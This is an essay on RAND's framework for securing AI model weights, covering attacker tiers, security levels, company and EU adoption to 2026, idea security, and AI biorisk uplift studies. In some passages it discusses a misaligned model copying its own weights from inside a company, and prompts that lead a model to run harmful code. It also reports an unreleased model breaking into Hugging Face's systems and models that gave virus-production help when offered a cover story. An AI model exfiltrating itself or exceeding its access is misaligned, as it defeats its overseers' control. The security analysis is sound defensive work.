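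The section on human intelligence has a warning that is particularly relevant to the safety community. A spy can lie to an employee about whom he works for and why, choosing an employer and a purpose that the employee would approve of. If the employee believes that AI is advancing too fast, Nevo and colleagues say, the spy can invent a scheme that is supposed to slow it down.

The vectors are a subset of the steps in the kill chain. RAND kept only the actions that directly bring an attacker closer to the weights, including some that involve no computers, such as bribery and armed robbery. It did not use the structure of MITRE ATT&CK, partly to spare readers outside the security industry the extra terminology.

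An attacker would usually combine several attack vectors. They might get a researcher's password through a phishing email, use it to gain wider access, and then find a forgotten copy of the weights left over from training. Blocking any one of these steps would stop this attack, but the attacker might instead bribe a technician or break in through a supplier. Nevo and colleagues therefore stress that strong protection against malicious code does not make up for weak protection against bribery or burglary.

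### From a score to a level of defence

For each vector and each tier, RAND estimated a feasibility score from 1 to 5:

| Score | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | Over 80% |

The chance refers to a single operation against a single target. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only widely available security. If a vector involves beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed that the target had that defence too. The score depends on whether the weakness exists and whether the attacker is able and willing to exploit it. A great power could easily seize an office building, but a military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, presumably because few governments would accept the retaliation.

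An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if he needs other attacks to steal them. The scores therefore don't give the chance of a completed theft. Multiplying them along a chain of attacks wouldn't give it either, because each score already accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out the earlier attacks it depends on, so those attacks would be counted twice.

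RAND asked experts for estimates, showed them tentative scores, revised the scores after their comments and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or verbal judgments, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It also threw out opinions that known cases contradicted. This procedure was looser than the biology study's, in which eight experts scored most of the plans under fixed rules. The scores are summaries of what a few well-informed people thought in 2024, not measurements.

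An example shows how a score turns into a defence. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, so no update exists to fix it. For "finding and exploiting individual zero-days", Nevo and colleagues give these scores:

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of success | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

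The rising scores fit the prices of zero-days, which sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC2 operation could spend its whole budget on one of the cheapest. An OC3 operation can afford many of them, though not the most expensive. Price is a poor guide to what a state can do, because a state keeps a stock of such flaws and can reuse them.

The defences also have five levels, SL1 to SL5, and each should withstand the operations of the tier with the same number. RAND introduces a defence against a vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. For individual zero-days, OC2 is the first tier to do so, with a score of 2, so the defence belongs in SL2. If RAND had set the threshold at a better than even chance of success, the defence would have entered at SL3.

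In practice, much of the defence against zero-days comes at SL3. A company at SL2 looks for flaws in its own systems and hires outsiders to test them, which may find some zero-days before an attacker does. Nevo and colleagues wait until SL3 to tell it to assume that attackers already have some, and to set up two independent layers of security so that one flaw is not enough. They say that the scores informed the levels but didn't determine them, and that they settled the details in repeated consultations with experts, so a reader can't work out the levels from the table of scores alone.

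Still, applying the rule to all 38 vectors shows where the new difficulties arise. These counts come from going through the table row by row:

| Level | New vectors to defend against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Fraudulent emails, exposed passwords, software without the latest updates |
| SL2 | 5 | Individual zero-days, tampering with suppliers' code |
| SL3 | 14 | Bribery, extortion, direct physical access |
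| SL4 | 8 | Agents who apply for jobs, armed break-in, reading signals that hardware gives off |
| SL5 | 1 | Military takeover |

The largest jump comes at SL3, where a company first has to guard against bribed staff and intruders in the server room. The top two tiers use almost the same vectors, but OC5 operations are much better at them. OC5 scores 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors, while OC4 does so on nine.

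Nine vectors score 1 for the first three tiers and above 1 for OC4 or OC5: the eight that enter at SL4, and military takeover. In the text, however, Nevo and colleagues say there are eight, perhaps because they counted only the vectors that both OC4 and OC5 can use, which would leave out military takeover. In the summary, they say that about a dozen are probably out of reach for non-state actors. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument. These vectors require defences that a company worried only about criminals might never consider.

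### What a score of 1 means

It would be a mistake to treat a score of 1 as safety. Suppose that an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, well within the range for a score of 1, and that 20 operations try it independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent. RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the total chance, but its rule for placing defences takes no account of how many attempts a company should expect. The number is likely to be highest for the weakest attackers, since the world contains far more amateur hackers than intelligence services. A defence may thus stay out of SL1 although one amateur or another would probably get through in the end.

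The band for a score of 1 is also very wide. It covers both a hobbyist's chance of taking over a data centre by military force and an attack that works one time in six. If each of the 20 operations has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent, but if each has a 20 per cent chance, it is almost 99 per cent.

However, this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 20 groups try the same flaw and the company has already fixed it, all 20 fail. In reality only some attempts will be linked in this way, so if each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is somewhere between 10 and 88 per cent.

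The scores make even SL1 look less reassuring. The imaginary target has security equivalent to SL1, which RAND defines as enough to "likely thwart amateur attempts". Yet amateurs score 3, a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, on fraudulent messages, exposed credentials and software without the latest updates. The scores are compatible with the definition only because success in the table means completing one step towards the weights, and an amateur who completes one step may never manage the next. Nevo and colleagues say that SL1 gives no reliable security against any but the most trivial attackers.

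### Five levels of defence

Nevo and colleagues describe a benchmark for each level, a list of the measures they estimate to be the minimum. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system should do | Some of the new measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" amateur attempts (OC1) | A second proof of identity besides the password; software updates, usually within two weeks |
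| SL2 | "can likely thwart" most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers; physical security keys; tests by outside specialists |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorized staff; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Limits on data output built into the hardware; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
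| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations (OC5) | A completely isolated network, except for models in use by customers; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

The number of defensive layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again from SL4 to SL5 because states have so many zero-days. Two layers may stop a gang with one or two zero-days, but a state with fifty can probably find one for each layer. From SL4 upwards, Nevo and colleagues also don't rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

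One of the SL3 measures makes the weights slow to steal by limiting how much data can leave the server that holds them. Researchers may still run any code they like on that server. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of the suggested limits, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy. Because a compressed copy or a part of the model could still be dangerous, Nevo and colleagues recommend treating the weights as at most a tenth of their real size, which brings the time down to about 28 years.

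Nevo and colleagues' other example is much looser. It gives each of perhaps 50 approved researchers an account with a quota of one gigabyte a month. A single account would need 83 years to copy a terabyte, but someone who controlled all 50 would need only 20 months, or two months for a tenth of the model. That rate exceeds the overall limit they suggest in the same passage, which is 1 per cent of the weights per year. The idea seems sound, but a company would have to set a single limit across all its accounts. They add that the method would fail if much smaller models became dangerous.

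SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access: 100 can run code under an output limit, 50 can work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies. The access restrictions would hinder some AI safety researchers. Those who work on interpretability try to find out how a model works by examining its internal calculations, often using software with full access to the weights. Nevo and colleagues say that current versions of popular interpretability tools don't meet any of the SL3 options. A laboratory could rebuild the tools or move the work to an isolated room, but either would probably slow the research, so protecting a model from theft may make it harder to find out whether the model is safe.

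SL5, the highest level, is defined more cautiously than SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations it is meant for, a prediction that a successful attack would count against. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them, which requires only that a reasonable person could make the claim. The caution is deliberate, since Nevo and colleagues say nobody can achieve SL5 at present. Some of its measures still have to be developed, the company would probably need help from national security agencies, and the work might take five years. The researchers also consider it currently infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states.

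There is also very little evidence for judging claims about OC5. The government experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that studying only the known cases would make states look weaker than they are. That is probably right, but it means readers have to take the estimates for the top tiers largely on trust. A company that had seen no sign of theft would not know whether its defences had held.

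### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weak attackers. They disagreed more about spying, burglary and attacks through suppliers, and about what states can do. Some of their sharpest disagreements about attack vectors were over side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions, and access to large numbers of zero-days.

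The experts also disagreed about the levels themselves. Nevo and colleagues found broad agreement on SL1 and SL2 and arguments about details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, some experts thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The top two levels take a great deal of money and research time, which would be wasted if the first group is right and would still not stop the attackers who matter most if the second is. RAND's top two levels are a compromise between these positions, and Nevo and colleagues could not determine from the interviews which was correct.

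Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. They were also divided over limits on data output. Supporters thought the limits very useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents thought them ineffective and harmful.

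Most experts agreed that nobody knew much about AI-specific attacks. Their views on model extraction (working out a model's weights from its answers) ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The table gives it a 1 for OC1 to OC3, even though researchers had recovered a small part of OpenAI's models through ordinary access. Nevo and colleagues call for more research, particularly on whether part of the weights would be any use to an attacker.

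The experts overwhelmingly agreed on two recommendations, which were to get the basic security infrastructure right and to adopt confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. They thought confidential computing would be a major improvement to the security of model weights, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

### What the scale leaves out

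RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Mimicry means using a model's answers to train another model to behave like it. The study does not cover source code, training data, architecture, how to respond after a theft, or measures that governments could take themselves. It also excludes models whose developers have already released the weights to the public, since anyone can download those weights and there is no point in guarding a copy.

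Two other exclusions matter more to the safety community. RAND excludes misuse through legitimate access, so the scale doesn't apply to the would-be terrorists in the biology study, who typed questions into a chatbot. A company could reach SL5 and still sell access to a model that gives subscribers dangerous help. RAND also excludes the model's integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with the model or its behaviour, except where manipulating the model would help someone steal the weights.

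Nevo and colleagues leave others to decide how much security a given model needs, based on how dangerous it is and whether similar capabilities are available elsewhere. In the terms of the biology study, somebody still has to estimate the uplift that a thief would gain. RAND's scale helps once a company or government has decided that a model is worth protecting, which was the point sceptics disputed.

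In the report's seven chapters and detailed list of attack vectors, Nevo and colleagues never describe a model stealing its own weights. The closest cases are among the AI-specific vectors, where a person seeking the weights uses or targets a model. The attacker may word a prompt so that the model writes and runs harmful code, exploit a program that doesn't check the model's output carefully enough, or manipulate a model that a company uses to screen its network traffic.

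RAND's definitions are hard to apply to an attacker that isn't human. They measure an operation by its people, working time and budget, and they require the attacker to be willing. A misaligned model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would need no staff and perhaps no money. It would resemble an insider, because it would already be running on the company's machines, but the insiders in OC3 are people with jobs and grievances. The theft would fall within RAND's scope, since the weights would leave without permission, but none of the five tiers would describe the model that took them.

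Some of the defences might also work against an AI system inside the company. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour slows down copying whether a person or a program is doing it, and a second layer of security doesn't depend on who broke through the first. But a company that followed RAND's threat model would test these defences by hiring people to act as spies, criminals and dishonest employees, and would have no reason under that model to check what its own AI system could do from inside.

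## 2024 to 2026: who adopted the security levels and how RAND extended them

RAND's security levels were voluntary, and they spread because AI companies needed a way to say in their safety policies how well they would protect their model weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's levels throughout, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions one of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses different terms. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), cites RAND's report but does not require any of its levels.

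| Source | RAND level | Models concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2 with additions ("SL2+") | Models that could add severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks or manipulation |
| Google DeepMind | SL3 | Models that have substantially sped up AI development |
| Google DeepMind | SL4 | Models that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost |
| Anthropic | Roughly SL4, as advice to the whole industry | Models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate top research teams |
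| OpenAI | None in its rules for choosing safeguards | Models with "High" or "Critical" capabilities |
| EU code | None required | Models with systemic risk, unless a more capable model is free to download |

### What three companies promise

Google DeepMind (2025) first attached security levels to dangerous capabilities in February 2025, to show where it most needed to prevent theft. It chose Security Level 2 for models that people could misuse. In April 2026 it raised this to Security Level 2+, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The added measures address insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, and may include background checks, an insider-risk team and a round-the-clock search for intruders.

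Google DeepMind's SL2+ is aimed at much the same attackers as RAND's SL3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3). Google DeepMind still treats SL3 as a separate level, even though it says it adopts the goals of RAND's levels and not their lists of measures. It reserves some measures for SL3, including those that stop one person from reaching the weights alone. With SL2+, Google DeepMind seems to be promising to make attacks harder for OC3 attackers, but not to stop them.

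Google DeepMind stops there because the groups that would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources, and it thinks they are unlikely to carry out a theft at the level of OC3. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same. A small group could get a model it could never have stolen itself if a criminal syndicate stole the weights and sold them, or if an intelligence service stole them and then lost them. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that helps with cyber attacks, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage, and concludes that more security against this risk would probably not be worth the harm to innovation.

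Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger security when a model can speed up AI research, because a thief could use the model to build stronger ones. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated progress, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any research team at Google. According to the framework, the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together. At every level, the company may accept weaker security if this matches what other developers apply to similar models, so a careless competitor could lower the standard for everyone.

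Anthropic has the same worry about competitors, so it separates its own plans from its advice to the industry, and mentions SL4 only in the advice. It says it will keep or improve its existing protections and run "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It also promises to delay development until it has a strong safety case, but only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says the company had earlier committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some of these protections make sense only if other companies match them, and GovAI counts a RAND security level among them.

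Anthropic's advice also makes the list of threat actors depend on politics. Developers would have to defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, while actors inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. In Singer's terms, an agreement would lower a government's estimate of its rival's intent, so the required security would fall even though the rival was as capable as before.

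OpenAI's 2025 policy distinguishes harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model and describes safeguards for each. OpenAI says its approach to security is similar but follows "the relevant security threat models". In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, members of the RAND weights team complained that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

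In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. One unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes research computers cut off from the internet, with teams of OpenAI's strongest models trying to get out. RAND also recommended isolated networks, but mainly to keep people away from the model weights.

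### Which insiders count?

Until its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic used its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 Security Standard specified which attackers Anthropic would protect its models from. On 14 May 2025, the company changed a footnote to the standard, which it called a minor revision. According to the update log in Anthropic (2026), the earlier footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

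An insider had previously needed to be both highly skilled and under a state's influence to fall outside the standard. Afterwards either was enough. If the difference between "sophisticated" and "highly sophisticated" is ignored, the change looks like this:

| Insider | Before 14 May 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |
| Skilled and acting alone | Not excluded | Excluded |
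| Unskilled and working for a state | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Unskilled and acting alone | Not excluded | Not excluded |

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, objected that a company should not lower its standards at the last minute to meet them.

Anthropic may still have had defences against the insiders its amended standard excluded. In October 2024 it had announced plans for an insider threat programme, a rule that more than one person must approve access to the weights, and fake weights to lure intruders. These measures would hinder a skilled employee. The amendment reduced what Anthropic promised, but outsiders could not tell from it whether the actual defences had changed.

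The list of attackers made the dispute precise. If Anthropic had promised only "strong security", nobody could have shown that the promise had shrunk. But the list could not settle who counts as sophisticated, or how dangerous a model must be before a company has to plan for such people. If "sophisticated" covers everyone with access to the computers that hold the weights, the standard leaves out the employees who could steal the weights most easily. A company at SL3 should be able to thwart insiders, so ASL-3 after May 2025 was weaker than SL3 in this respect, despite the matching number.

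By July 2026 Anthropic was recommending much stronger security for models that could automate research. It says developers of such models should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, cannot do catastrophic harm. This is again advice to the industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally.

### The EU code, and governments

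The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to putting RAND's levels into law. Companies sign it voluntarily, and it describes how they can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 16 commitments that applied only to models with systemic risk. Its security commitment appears to have used SL3 as a minimum. *Safety Security Framework*, an example policy from METR that seems to follow the draft, calls for measures "meeting at least RAND SL3".

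In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, the AI ethics scholar Joanna Bryson (2025) asked why the draft mentioned only non-state actors, and wanted the words "or AI systems" deleted where they followed "humans". She argued that a legal text should never present AI systems as responsible actors, and cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Her concern is reasonable in a text about responsibility, but a security team can plan for what a program might do without holding the program responsible, just as it plans for a flood.

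The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, published in July 2025, requires each company to set a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors it will defend against. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", which could include states. The code later cites RAND's report as an example of guidance. In their reports to the EU's AI Office, companies must explain how far their measures agree with international standards or with guidance of this kind.

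The drafters kept RAND's way of starting from the attacker, but a company does not have to state the attacker's resources in its Security Goal. Two companies could both promise to stop "non-state actors", though one might mean a hobbyist with $1,000 and the other a syndicate with $1 million. The code limits this difference by listing security measures in an appendix. A company may replace some of them with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but it has to justify the alternatives to the AI Office.

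In the United States, RAND's researchers were still trying to persuade officials to act. Their essay for IFP asks the National Security Council and the White House science office to lead a "sprint" of two to three years towards SL5. It also asks the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study, with the Defense and Energy Departments, whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. The essay cites no American rule that uses the levels. Agencies may use them in classified work or in contracts, but nothing public cited here shows that an American or British authority has required a particular level. The EU code, which uses RAND's types of attacker but not its numbered levels, is therefore the best evidence of what government readers took from the scale.

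### Safety researchers use the levels against the companies

The safety community, whose worries had prompted RAND's work, also began to use the levels to judge company policies. METR asked for SL3 in its example policy, and GovAI used the levels to explain what Anthropic had given up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of Anthropic naming SL4. OpenAI's 2025 policy did not name a level, and a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that its directions for preventing misuse were fine but that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

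RAND's security level (SL) numbers make companies' promises easier to compare, but a reader who compares only those numbers will miss dangers that have no level. For example, Anthropic's recommendations include a separate entry, with no RAND level, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The measures it lists are monitoring, code review and evidence that models do not tend to deceive.

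The levels are also much better evidence of what security companies plan than of what they have in place. According to the essay for IFP, written before Google DeepMind moved to SL2+, the company planned SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties. That plan is now out of date, and Google DeepMind says that its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which are the easiest to meet. The IFP essay states that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. None of these estimates comes from a published inspection of a company's defences.

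### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A rival that cannot steal a model may still be able to steal the knowledge of how to build one. RAND calls such knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate their value from the history of language models between 2012 and 2023, when better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. After t months, the computing power needed is

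C(t) = C₀ × (1/2)^(t/8)

where C₀ is the amount needed at the start. After one year the figure falls to about 35 per cent, so the same computers go almost three times as far. After two years it falls to an eighth. If the trend held, a company whose methods were two years behind could make up for them with eight times the computing power, or with a successful theft.

Unlike a file of weights, an idea fits in an engineer's memory or on one page. The limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND suggested for weights would let a three-kilobyte page of text through in less than half a minute. A visitor might also see the idea on a screen, or a researcher might mention it to a friend at a conference. Companies keep weights on a few servers, but the same idea may be in code, documents, chat messages and several people's heads.

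RAND therefore made a second list, with 44 attack vectors in nine categories, and a second scale, the insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5. Each level matches the operational capacity with the same number. RAND renamed the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to avoid confusion. A company that wants to protect its insights also needs suitable protection for its weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But the two levels can differ. A company might choose WSL4 and ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely to target its weights.

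The experts RAND consulted rated espionage through people, and the exploitation of weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers in all five tiers. In the list for weights, by contrast, companies had to defend against bribery only from SL3 up. This makes the tiers less informative for secrets. If an amateur can learn a secret by listening at a party, a company learns little about what to do from knowing that the attacker is an amateur.

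RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization, dividing information so that few people know a whole secret and few computers hold it. At ISL1 and ISL2 this is mostly ordinary good practice. At ISL3 a company has to classify its data formally, divide its networks, check its suppliers and run an insider threat programme. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated rooms shielded against stray signals, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because ideas are part of everyone's daily work. Some of the measures may also need government help and years of preparation.

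Limiting employees to the information they need probably reduces safety as well, since people who see only one part of a project are less likely to notice that the whole is dangerous. Anthropic promises to show at least 200 employees its unredacted reports on the risks of its models, and the public versions may omit details of training methods. A strict need-to-know rule would be hard to reconcile with this promise. RAND describes the security that a given insight would need against a given attacker, but leaves the company to decide which insights deserve it.

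### A data centre for SL5

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues said that nobody could reach SL5 yet and that getting there might take five years. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, presents a design for an SL5 facility that its researchers say "can be implemented today using proven technologies". The design covers only part of the problem, so it contradicts the 2024 statement less than it seems to. The data centres would be used only for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers.

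The designers divide the system into strictly separated parts and place data diodes between them, which let data pass in only one direction. An intruder who gets a command in through one channel therefore cannot use that channel to get the weights out. The designers use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification, for the most critical components. They also leave out every feature the facility does not need, since each one could contain a flaw.

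The resulting data centre would be awkward to use because its software would be fixed, its outside connections would be limited, and few people could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these restrictions make it unsuitable for most other work. A mass-market chatbot run this way would lose much of what customers expect. RAND next recommends starting detailed design and building prototypes, so "today" refers to the available technology rather than a finished building.

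The design also protects a model only after it arrives. Its developer has to train it somewhere else, probably on a much larger system that many researchers use, and a spy could steal the weights there first. In the essay for IFP, the RAND researchers propose starting with small inference facilities, which could also be used in an emergency to secure a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 facilities would come later and, they estimate, would cost tens of billions of dollars.

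### Who would check?

A company that claims SL3 is assessing itself unless an outsider inspects it. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to change this by studying seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care organizations. They also interviewed experts from government and industry. This time, RAND disclosed that Open Philanthropy helped fund the work.

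They conclude that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. They then compare four approaches:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorization to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
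| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

By these ratings, which are the researchers' judgments, the approaches that achieve more security also burden companies more, so officials have to weigh one against the other. Under the strongest approach, Congress would pass a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, test their defences by trying to break in, and suspend operations if necessary. The federal authorization scheme would reach only companies that want government business, and strict rules might lead some of them to give up that business. An industry body would know the technology better but might set easy standards to attract members.

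Mitch and colleagues do not say which approach is best. They say that officials who believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophe may be justified in choosing strict government standards, while those with a more measured view may prefer a lighter approach. The choice therefore still depends partly on whether frontier AI could cause catastrophe, which the safety community and its critics disagreed about before RAND became involved.

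Any such regime would also face the objection that security levels encourage box-ticking. A company could buy the listed measures, announce that it had reached SL3 and stop thinking about attackers, who could use methods the list didn't cover. Nevo and colleagues anticipated this. In a passage that Google DeepMind quotes, they call their benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and say that the lists should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them.

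The reply is fair, and Google DeepMind cites it to explain why it adopts RAND's goals but not its benchmarks. However, it is harder for an inspector to check whether a company's defences are "generally aligned" with a goal than whether it has two independent layers of security. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a government regime combine some prescribed measures, some required outcomes and penetration tests by the government. The tests would show whether skilled people could get in, which a list of purchases or a stated goal cannot show.

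## 2024 to 2026: uplift measured again with stronger models

How closely a company should guard a model depends on what a thief could do with it. RAND's first red-team study had found no significant uplift for biological weapons. Over the next two years, some RAND researchers became much more worried, other groups ran larger experiments, and AI companies added uplift to their rules for choosing safeguards.

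The sceptics still had a good case in December 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, concluded that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had said much the same in January. The review also argued that nobody had a detailed theory, or data, connecting better information at the planning stage with eventual harm.

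In 2024, RAND's Greg McKelvey and four co-authors published *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* in Nature (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). It described how Los Alamos National Laboratory was testing whether GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. In June 2025, McKelvey and the academic Roger Brent released a working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, and RAND published the final version on 31 December. In RAND's summary, Brent and McKelvey call models "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". Less than two years earlier, RAND had told its newsletter subscribers that existing models could not help plan such an attack.

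The two statements concern different models and come from different researchers, and RAND issued the second in a series for expert perspectives, so this was not quite a reversal by the institution. But an official who read only the headlines would have thought that RAND had changed its position.

### Does know-how protect us?

Brent and McKelvey challenge the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words. Many safety assessments had relied on it, assuming that an amateur with a perfect recipe would still fail without the hands-on skill that comes from years in a laboratory.

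Brent and McKelvey's main counterexample is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and worked alone from information on the internet. When something went wrong, he worked out why and tried again, and he kept notes so that others could follow him. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, reports that Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses. They also cite earlier efforts to document how scientists construct viruses as evidence that text can convey such work.

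From these cases they derive a list of "elements of success", what a person must get right in any technical project, and argue that a language model can describe each in words. They then held long conversations about producing a known live virus with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged the guidance accurate. According to the Virginia commentary, they also found that a plausible cover story could get models to help.

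The conversations are decent evidence of what the models could say, but they don't measure uplift, because nobody tried to follow the instructions and there was no comparison group with only the internet. Breivik's case is also weak evidence of uplift, since he succeeded without any AI. If he shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult laboratory work from websites, then the baseline and the overall danger are higher than officials thought, but AI's contribution may be small. He is also only one success. People who tried something similar and gave up rarely leave a manual, and Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more people, failed with its bacterium.

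Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, defends the older view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her best evidence comes from the Soviet programme, in which a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until a team of the original scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local plant took three more years, and the whole effort took five. She argues that some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not be aware of it, some to a team, and some to the habits of an organization, so nobody could put all of it into a chatbot or get it out of one. A beginner also could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

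The Soviet case is strong evidence against the claim that instructions are enough. It is weaker evidence about small groups, because the staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to manufacture a weapon for a state, a much larger job than most terrorists would attempt. The disagreement is also partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means knowledge that people can't put into words, then a model putting a piece of knowledge into words shows only that this piece wasn't tacit. The reader may still be unable to do the task, just as someone can read a complete description of a swimming stroke and still be unable to swim.

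### What benchmarks measure

Testing models is cheaper than testing people, so most of the evidence comes from tests of models without human participants. OpenAI even uses multiple-choice questions to test tacit knowledge. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes questions, written with RAND's former partner Gryphon Scientific, that only people who have tried the procedure themselves should be able to answer. Every model tested scored above 63 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80 per cent, the experts' consensus score. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight benchmarks and found dramatic improvement between late 2022 and April 2025.

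RAND built similar tools. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used software to grade instructions that models wrote for common laboratory procedures. They found the instructions relevant, but cautioned that they did not yet know how accurate the grader was.

By 2026 the difficulty was that models had become too good for many of the tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

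P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

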